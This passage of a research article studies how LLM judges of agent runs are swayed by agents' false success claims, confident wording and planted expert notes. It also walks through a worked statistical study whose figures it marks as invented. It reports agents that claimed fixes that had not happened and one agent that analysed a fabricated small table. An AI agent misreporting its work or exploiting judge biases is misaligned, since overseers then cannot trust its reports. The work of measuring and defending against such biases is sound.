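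Claims of completion may also carry some information. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files and counted how many each review missed. Reviews that read from every file missed 32% of them, those that falsely claimed to be complete missed 58%, and those that admitted a gap missed 77%. Part of the difference between the last two figures arises because admissions were more common in a review of mathematical proofs, where the defects were hardest to find. Even so, a judge that rated work with an admission of failure below work with a claim of success would often have been right about which was worse.

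### Removing or rewriting the agent's message

When Advani removed the closing message, the AUROC for separating false successes from real ones rose for four judges, by up to 0.08, and fell slightly for the fifth. Removing all the agent's prose raised the AUROC for three judges and lowered it for two. With about 100 runs in each group, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

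Changes in AUROC would be a poor test of bias even if they were precise, because successful runs presumably end in confident messages too. If such a message lowers every failure score by 0.2, removing it raises the scores of successful runs and of failed runs that claim success by the same amount, and the AUROC stays the same. The change in the average failure score of the failed runs would be a better measure.

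In Advani's rewriting test, which is closer to a proper experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures to claim success and left the tool calls unchanged. For example, a message saying that a refund needed manual approval was changed to say that the refund had gone through. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases (24%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 39%). The word-frequency classifier changed its verdict in 10 of 50 (20%). The test resembles the invented progress in *Gaming the Judge*, but it edits only the last message.

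The rewrite removed a true admission and added a false claim. A judge that relied on the admission would have less reason to fail the run, even if it ignored the false claim. A third version with the closing message deleted would separate the two effects, and a neutral rewrite would show how much of the effect comes from GPT-4o's wording.

A larger experiment suggests that the false claim may have little effect by itself. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave three judges code changes that 21 versions of coding agents had written for 100 software issues. The judges saw each change both alone and with the agent's final message. Among the about 820 changes that failed their tests, adding the message shifted the acceptance rate by −1.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. All three 95% intervals included zero, and none extended above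 3.5 points.

These results can be reconciled with Advani's. Submitting a code change already implies that the work is finished, so a message confirming this gives the judge little new information. An agent that admits failure gives the judge information it might otherwise lack, and Advani's edit removed that information. Li's judges could also read the whole code change, so they may have relied less on the agent's account. However, Li compared a message with no message, so the result doesn't establish that a confident message has the same effect as a cautious one.

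Judges can also overlook a false statement without being persuaded by it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs of a simulated support desk and added one of four invented promises to the agent's final reply. A 14-billion-parameter judge told to check every step hardly compared the reply with the agent's actions. It flagged only 9 of 50 such replies, and 8 of those 9 contained the same promise. The judge did check the actions closely, catching all 200 faults that Mohammadi had planted in the tool calls and raising no false alarms on 100 clean runs.

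A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% of the runs before the edit and 50% after the edit added an invented promise. Only 16 percentage points of its seemingly better detection rate therefore reflect the promise.

A false claim in a step midway through a run can also change what the agent does next. Suppose the hotel agent's payment fails, and an edit adds a claim to its rationale that the room is booked. The agent may reread this and stop, so the step's true value might fall from 0.60 to 0.20. If the judge's rating rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the bias is 0.10 − (−0.40) = 0.50. Researchers who assume the edit left the step's value unchanged would measure a bias of only 0.10.

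### A false note from an expert

Brown and colleagues told tool-using judges that a domain expert had already passed or failed a run, so the claim came from outside the agent's step. They tested four judges on five sets of tasks, with about 980 runs per judge, and used a program or other fixed check to determine the true outcome.

A judge's starting verdict is the majority of its three assessments without the note, and the note always contradicted it. Brown and colleagues report

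harmful flip rate = correct starting verdicts that became wrong / correct starting verdicts

The flip rate covers only verdicts that started out correct, so that corrections aren't counted as harm. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, started with 747 correct verdicts, and the note overturned 287 of them (38%). The note also corrected 150 of the judge's mistakes. Counting every change would give a flip rate of 45%.

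The other judges' harmful flip rates, calculated from the same counts, were 28% for GPT-OSS-120B, 24% for Qwen3-235B and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper's headline figure of up to 40% is close to the overall rate for Opus 4.7. Rates for single sets of tasks vary much more, from 3% to 77%, though the 77% comes from only 47 verdicts.

Without a note, Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four judges, at 76%. If a false note were added to every case that a judge had gotten right, Opus 4.7's accuracy would fall to 47%, the lowest of the four.

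#### When deferring is reasonable

Deferring to an expert isn't always a mistake. Suppose a judge is right 76% of the time and an expert 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree about whether a run succeeded, the probability that the expert is right is

(0.90 × 0.24) / (0.90 × 0.24 + 0.10 × 0.76) = 0.74

A judge with no other information should then agree with the expert. Brown and colleagues made the note wrong whenever the judge was right, and a judge had no way to detect this.

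But the judges often had much better information than their average accuracy suggests. In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge counted the records, checked their contents and passed the run with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, it made much the same checks and acknowledged that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the run in deference to the expert. It should have given such strong direct evidence more weight than an unexplained opinion.

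#### Which notes had the most effect

To find out what made the note persuasive, Brown and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the types of error in each of a set of failed runs. The note named the possible error types, and the researchers measured how many more types the judge marked with it. If the judge marked two of seven types without the note and five with it, the effect is 3/5, or 60%. The table gives the strongest and weakest versions of each property.

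| Property of the note | Strongest version | Weakest version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | States that the errors are present: 65% | Asks the judge to verify them: 22% |
| Source | Domain expert: 80% | Earlier model judge: 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely": 62% | "Possibly": 22% |
| Position | Judge's instructions: 77% | Five of the agent's turns: 34% |

The comparison with a placebo of equal length rules out extra text and the mere mention of a source as explanations. A claim with no stated source had an effect of 62%, compared with 54% for one attributed to an automated checker. A confident statement in the judge's instructions evidently influenced it even without an expert's name attached.

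These percentages measure how much the note influenced the judges, but not how often the judges were wrong, because there was no independent answer for which types of error each run contained. They also don't directly measure how judges respond to an agent's own prose, because the note reported someone else's review even when it appeared among the agent's turns.

A much weaker note, from someone who admitted only skimming the run, overturned 8% of correct verdicts across all judges. Some of those changes could be noise from rerunning the judges on borderline runs.

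### Claims of failure and claims of success

False notes of failure generally did more damage than false notes of success. The table gives the harmful flip rates across the four judges.

| Tasks | False note of failure | False note of success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| File management | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Command line | 28% | 5% |
| Software issues | 21% | 36% |

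This may be partly because a claim of failure is harder to refute than a claim of success. A run fails if it misses a single requirement, so even after a judge has confirmed ten requirements, the expert may have found an eleventh that the run missed. Brown and colleagues suggest that the software tasks were different because the agent's own passing tests made its failures easier to excuse, or because the judges' training data included this well-known benchmark.

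Xu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in judges that score answers, with unfavourable cues usually moving scores further than favourable ones. Advani tested only edits that turned admissions of failure into claims of success. Nobody has yet made the reverse edit to Advani's runs, so it is unknown whether a false admission of failure would move a judge more than a false claim of success.

### How the judges went wrong

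Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three kinds. In over-trust, the judge found the right answer and then abandoned it, as with the 200 records. In hallucination, it invented evidence or a requirement. One judge confirmed that a text-editing script met every condition, then marked it down because two of its commands were not "meaningful", which the task did not require. In under-investigation, the judge stopped checking too soon. One agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but built its own table of 12 and analysed that instead. The judge discovered this after 30 tool calls when it had no note, but when a note claimed success, it stopped after 11 and rated the work 95% complete.

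Three people independently labelled 97 of the flips. By majority, 73% were over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination. Models that labelled the same flips also used the over-trust label most often, but they used the hallucination label nearly three times as often as the people did.

The two Claude judges flipped more often in runs where they took more turns to investigate. A judge probably spends longer on unclear runs, which are also easier to flip, so this doesn't mean that investigating made the judges more suggestible.

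### Warnings and access to the facts

Brown and colleagues compared the warning not to defer to earlier reviews with three other remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last column of the table applies the rates to a judge that gets 75 of 100 runs right without a note, assuming every run then comes with a note that contradicts the judge's original verdict.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Correct out of 100 |
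|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 69 |
| Warning | 5% | 12% | 74 |
| Evidence cited for each requirement | 16% | 19% | 68 |
| Rules drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% | 72 |
| Second check of "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% | 70 |

By this measure, the warning nearly restores the judge's original accuracy, while requiring the judge to cite evidence leaves it slightly less accurate than doing nothing. The 18% is higher than the 11% calculated from the full counts, probably because it gives each set of tasks equal weight. The warning and the rules may work less well in practice, because Brown and colleagues wrote them knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

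Tools help a judge only if they return the fact that the judge needs. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive that held 4,772 documents from 1920. The search tool returned at most 20 documents and reported "Found 20 document(s)". Judges who saw this output accepted the false answer that the archive held exactly 20. Each of three judges accepted all 30 false answers of this and similar kinds. When Jeffries changed the tool's output to state what it had left out, the judges rejected all 30.

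The question judges were asked also affected their verdicts. Jeffries gave judges 46 false answers that agents had actually written, along with the missing facts. The judges still accepted 61% of the answers when asked whether each was supported, but none when asked whether each was correct. Without the facts, they accepted at least 96% under either question.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) found a similar contrast for agents that repeatedly revise their own work. When the measure of success was hidden, a judge reading the transcript accepted 40% of the changes that made the work worse. On another task, where the specification was visible, the judge accepted no unproductive changes, although the agent still accepted some when judging its own work. This judge used the facts well when it had them, whereas the judges in Brown and colleagues often deferred even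 when they had the facts. This judge may have done better because it was not given an expert's opinion.

An agent's claims cannot influence a program that checks the final state. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to repair a database while a hidden process restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault, each time after a trial write had succeeded just before the fault returned, but the program marked all 11 runs as failures.

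For a single step, a program can similarly replace the agent's account of the present state. It can read the dates in the hotel form and give them to the judge. But the judge still has to forecast the chance that the agent will complete the booking, which the program can't look up, and a false claim can still influence that forecast.

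## A worked study of one judge and one feature

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a judge rates an agent's action higher when the rationale sounds confident. The example uses the hotel agent, which runs on a simulated booking site that researchers can reset. This study and all its figures are invented, but the findings attributed to named papers are real.

The judge receives the user's request, the run up to the step and the step itself, but nothing that happens afterwards. It estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely this agent is to complete the task from there, so the standard for its score is the step's true value.

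### Choosing the steps

The researchers take two steps from each of 100 booking tasks, one with a high true value and one with a low true value. They find these steps by running the agent 10 times from each of several hundred candidate steps. A step's value counts as high if at least 7 runs succeed and low if at most 3 do. They keep only steps with a neutral rationale, so the study measures the effect of adding confidence, not of removing it.

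The researchers use the screening runs only to sort the steps, and estimate value from fresh runs. A step with a true value of 0.5 succeeds in at least 7 of 10 runs about 17% of the time, so some steps pass as good through luck and do worse when the agent tries again. In the invented data, the good steps succeed in 82% of the screening runs but only 70% of the fresh ones. The bad steps succeed in 18% of the screening runs and 30% of the fresh ones.

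### Four versions of each rationale

A language model rewrites the rationale, and a program copies the action unchanged. The table shows the four versions for the filter step.

| Version | Rationale |
|---|---|
| Original | Some of the cheap rooms may be non-refundable, so I will filter for free cancellation first. |
| Confident | I will filter for free cancellation first, which is clearly the right move, because some of the cheap rooms may be non-refundable. |
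| Neutral again | I will filter for free cancellation first, because some of the cheap rooms may be non-refundable. |
| Placebo | I will filter for free cancellation first, which is my next action here, because some of the cheap rooms may be non-refundable. |

The study mainly compares the confident version with the one rewritten back to neutral. Both have passed through the rewriter, so the effects of its tidying should cancel out, as in the double rewrite from *RATE*. The placebo has as many words as the confident version, so comparing those two also removes the effect of length.

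The confident version still says that the rooms "may be" non-refundable. Changing this to "are" would add a claim about the hotels, so the study would measure the effects of both that claim and tone.

The judge rates each version five times, in separate calls and in random order, and never sees two versions together. That makes 200 × 4 × 5 = 4,000 ratings.

### How many steps and ratings the study needs

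Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models on the same questions. It works equally well for comparing two versions of the same steps:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²/K + σ²/K) / δ²

Here n is the number of steps, δ is the smallest shift worth detecting and K is the number of ratings per version. The rerun noise, σ, is the standard deviation of repeated ratings of the same text, and ω is the standard deviation of the real shift across steps. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size δ with a 5% false-alarm rate.

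The researchers set δ at 0.03 before collecting any data. A pilot gave σ = 0.10 and ω = 0.12. With these values, the formula gives a sample size of about 300 steps with one rating per version, 160 with five and 143 with ten. Ratings beyond the first few help little because they reduce only the rerun noise, not the variation in the shift from step to step.

The formula assumes independent steps, but two steps from the same task tend to shift together. If their shifts have a correlation of 0.3, the study needs 1.3 times as many steps, or about 208. With 200 steps, it can detect a shift of just over 0.03.

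Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the judge's sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is. Doing so changes the judge under study and can make scores vary more from one question to the next. In one of Miller's examples, a true/false test, the variance across questions triples when the temperature falls to zero.

Setting the temperature to zero does not make a judge fully repeatable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on the same pairs of answers at temperature zero. On one benchmark, two runs disagreed on 0.13% of pairs for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On another benchmark, the rate for Sonnet 4.5 was nearly 10%. Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns.

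### What a flip rate of 12% is worth

Suppose the developer plans to discard every step rated below 0.30. The researchers can then turn single ratings into accept-or-reject verdicts and count how many verdicts change between the first ratings of the neutral and confident versions. They also count how many change between two ratings of the same neutral text.

| Comparison over 200 steps | Rejected, then accepted | Accepted, then rejected | Flip rate |
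|---|---|---|---|
| Same neutral text twice | 9 | 9 | 9% |
| Neutral, then confident | 18 | 6 | 12% |

Verdicts flipped on 12% of the edited steps, but 9% flip with no edit. The excess is 3 percentage points, or six steps, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so it isn't clear evidence of an effect.

The total flip rate mostly hides a shift toward acceptance. Rerun noise flips equal numbers of verdicts each way, but the confident wording flips 18 steps from rejected to accepted and only 6 the other way, which raises the acceptance rate by 6 points.

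Researchers need to measure rerun noise on the same steps they edit, because it varies so much between items that an average from other steps could be far too high or too low. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI judges compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on that pair. But the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and on one pair the figure reached 56%.

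Both comparisons also have to count flips the same way. Ayyagari counts how often two runs disagree, while Yagubyan counts how often a run differs from the majority verdict. For a judge that accepts a step 80% of the time, the first method gives a flip rate of 32% and the second gives 20%.

A judge can have low rerun noise and still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that a judge that always prefers the first of two answers is perfectly repeatable but has the maximum possible position bias.

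#### Starting from one verdict only

Suppose the researchers had edited only the 26 steps the judge first rejected. The judge accepts 18 of them with the confident wording, so the study would report a flip rate of 69%. But the judge also accepts 9 of the same 26 (35%) when it rates the neutral text again.

The cause is regression to the mean. A step often falls below the cut-off partly because its rating happened to be low, so its next rating is likely to be higher regardless of the text.

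Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, produced an apparent psychological effect entirely in this way. Thirteen students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces and rated them again half an hour later. In between, they were told that other students' average ratings were on the screen but hidden from them. A computer had assigned each face an invented group rating, usually above or below the student's own. In the standard analysis, the students' ratings moved towards these group ratings, even though the students had never seen them. This happened because faces with high first ratings were more likely to have been assigned a lower group rating, and high ratings tend to fall the second time. The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen took the first rating into account.

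A study that starts from only one kind of verdict can also miss changes in the other direction. When Brown and colleagues gave judges the expert's note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 78 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 81 wrong verdicts to correct ones. Its accuracy over all the runs was 74.7% without the note and 75.1% with it.

The invented study avoids the problem by including every step, whatever its first rating. Researchers who want to study only rejected steps can select them with one set of ratings and measure the shift with another.

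### Checking that the edit preserves value

The confident wording might change what the agent does next, so the researchers run the agent onward from both the confident version and the version rewritten back to neutral. They do 25 fresh runs from each version of each step, plus 25 from the original for later use, for a total of 15,000 runs. At a minute and a half each, the runs take 375 hours one after another, or under four hours on 100 copies of the simulator.

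The agent succeeds in 50.5% of the runs from the confident versions and 50.0% of those from the neutral ones. The difference isn't significant, but that doesn't establish that the edit preserved value, since a small or noisy study would often miss a real difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and the claim almost always rested on a nonsignificant result.

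Lakens recommends an equivalence test instead. Before the experiment, researchers choose a margin within which a difference is too small to matter. They then run two tests, one to rule out a difference above the upper limit and one to rule out a difference below the lower limit. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

The margin in this invented study is ±0.03. The estimated difference is 0.005, and its 90% interval, from −0.011 to 0.021, lies within the margin, so the edit passes.

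The study uses 25 runs per version to make a pass likely if the edit is harmless. By Lakens's formula, this number of runs requires about 176 steps for an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero. Ten runs per version would require about 400.

### The average shift and its interval

The table shows the judge's average ratings.

| Version | Good steps | Bad steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
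| Original | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Confident | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Neutral again | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Placebo | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The effect of confidence is 0.65 − 0.58 = 0.07 when measured against the neutral rewrite. It is the same when measured against the placebo, so the confident version's extra words don't explain the shift. With a single rewrite, the estimate would have been 0.09.

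The researchers also rate each original five more times and compare the two batches of ratings. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test, because the true difference between two samples of the same thing is zero. Kaplan ran it on 40 versions of language models, and on one set of questions the 95% interval excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance. In the present study, the two batches differ by 0.003, well within the noise.

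To get an interval for the shift, the researchers resample whole tasks. *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* describes the procedure, known as a clustered bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100 in the study, putting each one back after it is drawn, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep both steps from each drawn task, with all their ratings, and calculate the average shift.
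3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The interval runs from 0.05 to 0.09, a margin of ±0.021. Treating the 200 steps as independent would have given ±0.019. The difference is small because each task supplies only two steps. With 20 steps from each of 10 tasks and the same correlation, the correct margin would be about ±0.049. Miller found a similar problem in a reading test with many questions per passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

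Confident wording raises the judge's scores by 0.04 for good steps (interval 0.01 to 0.07) and by 0.10 for bad steps (0.07 to 0.13). This narrows the gap between good and bad steps by 0.06 (0.03 to 0.09), from 0.32 to 0.26. Taking one good and one bad step from each task makes the estimate of the narrowing more precise, because anything that makes the judge more responsive on a particular task affects both steps and partly cancels when one shift is subtracted from the other.

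### Converting the shift into success probability

A shift of 0.07 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the judge's ratings normally rise with true value. The researchers can measure this on the unedited steps. They divide the steps into four equal groups by the number of successful screening runs, then compare each group's average rating with its success rate in the fresh runs.

| Successful screening runs | Success rate in fresh runs | Average rating |
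|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 2–3 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 7–8 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 9–10 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

A straight line fits these points closely:

rating = 0.16 + 0.8 × true value

The rating goes up by 0.08 when the chance of success goes up by 0.10. The rise in success probability that would have earned a shift of 0.07 is therefore

0.07 / 0.8 = 0.0875

Confident wording raises the judge's score by 0.07, as much as an action that raises the chance of booking the room by almost 9 percentage points. The equivalent is 12.5 points for bad steps and 5 points for good ones. The wording may have slightly raised the chance of success, but even at the top of the interval from the equivalence test, 0.021, that increase would account for only 0.8 × 0.021 ≈ 0.017 of the 0.07.

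Fitting the line to the 200 individual steps would make the slope too shallow. Each step's success rate comes from only 25 runs, and random error in the horizontal variable flattens a fitted line. The slope would be about 0.69 instead of 0.8, and the shift would seem to be worth 10 points instead of 9. The group averages avoid this because the screening runs that define the groups are separate from the runs that measure their value.

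The interval for the converted figure also has to allow for uncertainty in the slope. Health economists face the same problem when they divide a difference in cost by a difference in benefit. *Methods for analyzing cost effectiveness data from cluster randomized trials* resamples costs and benefits together to preserve the relationship between them. The researchers likewise recalculate both the shift and the slope for each resampled set of tasks, which gives an interval of about 6 to 12 percentage points.

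A curve may fit better than a straight line. If ratings flattened out near the top, so that the slope for good steps was only 0.4, the 0.04 shift in their ratings would correspond to 10 points instead of 5, and the judge would be nearly as biased on good steps as on bad ones. The conversion is also specific to this agent, because ratings might rise more or less steeply with true value for a different one.

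### When the bias changes a choice

Suppose the judge has to choose between two actions for the hotel agent. The true value is 0.70 for filtering for free cancellation and 0.65 for sorting the hotels by price. According to the fitted line, the judge rates them 0.72 and 0.68 on average. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that confident wording adds 0.07 to any rating.

| Rationales | Filter | Sort by price | Higher average rating |
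|---|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | 0.72 | 0.68 | Filter |
| Both confident | 0.79 | 0.75 | Filter |
| Only "sort by price" confident | 0.72 | 0.75 | Sort by price |

The bias cancels out and the ranking stays the same if every action comes with a confident rationale. If only the worse action has one, the judge prefers that action, and the agent's chance of success falls by 5 points. On average, the judge makes this error whenever the worse action's value is less than 0.0875 below the better one's.

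Rerun noise makes the change less abrupt. If the judge rates each action once, with noise of 0.10 per rating, it picks the worse action about 39% of the time when both rationales sound neutral or both sound confident. When only the worse action's rationale sounds confident, the rate rises to 58%.

In the study, confident wording raised the ratings of bad steps by 0.10 and good steps by only 0.04. A bad step rated less than 0.06 below a good one with neutral wording will therefore overtake it when both sound confident, so a developer can't remove the bias by making every rationale sound equally confident.

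### Adding a second feature

Confident rationales are often also long, and the two features may reinforce each other. To find out, researchers use a 2 × 2 design, in which the same rewriter produces all four combinations of short or long and neutral or confident.

| Average rating | Neutral | Confident | Effect of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Long | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.13 |

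The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

(0.74 − 0.61) − (0.65 − 0.58) = 0.06

If the effects added up, the long, confident version would score 0.58 + 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.68. It scores 0.74, so separate studies of length and confidence would underestimate what an agent gains by learning both.

An interaction, like the change in the gap between good and bad steps, is a difference between two effects. Measuring it as precisely as the average of the two effects therefore again takes about four times as many steps.

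In Brown and colleagues' experiment on false notes, some notes asserted that a run contained certain errors, while others told the judge to check for them. Each kind came both as a plain statement and as an instruction. The table shows how much each note changed the judge's ratings, as a percentage of the largest possible change.

| | Plain statement | Instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
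| Asserts the errors | 65.2 | 46.2 | 19.0 |
| Asks for a check | 21.6 | 23.9 | −2.3 |

Phrasing the note as a plain statement added 19 points for notes that asserted the errors but made almost no difference for notes that asked for a check. The average effect of about 8 points therefore doesn't describe either kind of note well.

The same design can test the double rewrite's assumption that tidying adds the same amount to every version's score. Researchers would use tidiness as the second feature, for example by adding typos to both the neutral and the confident rationale, and look for an interaction.

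### What the possible results would mean

Before seeing the ratings, the researchers write down how they will interpret each result. They count a shift as important only if its whole 95% interval lies above 0.03, because a highly repeatable judge can produce a statistically significant shift that is too small to matter. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) uses the same kind of margin for changed verdicts. The typical 2026 language model judge failed six of the twelve bias tests with a margin of 2 percentage points, but only three with a margin of 10.

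The table covers positive shifts, and the same rules apply in reverse to negative ones. The invented study gives the results in the first and seventh rows.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The shift's 95% interval lies above 0.03, and the edit passes the value test | The judge has a bias towards confident wording that is large enough to matter. |
| The shift's interval excludes zero but includes 0.03 | The judge responds to confidence, but more steps are needed to tell whether the effect matters. |
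| The shift's 95% interval excludes zero, and its 90% interval lies within ±0.03 | The bias is real but too small to matter. |
| The shift's 95% interval includes zero, and its 90% interval lies within ±0.03 | Any average bias is too small to matter, though opposite shifts for good and bad steps could still cancel. |
| The shift's 95% interval includes zero, and its 90% interval extends beyond ±0.03 | The study was too small to give an answer. |
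| The placebo moves ratings as much as the confident version does | The judge is responding to rewriting or extra words, and there is no evidence of a bias towards confidence. |
| Bad steps gain more than good ones | Confident wording makes it harder for the judge to tell good steps from bad, even if every step has it. |
| The edit fails the value test | The wording may have changed the agent's chance of success, so the researchers must subtract the shift it earned. |
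| The shift is 0.07, and the success rate rises by about 9 points | The higher ratings are deserved, and there is no sign of bias. |
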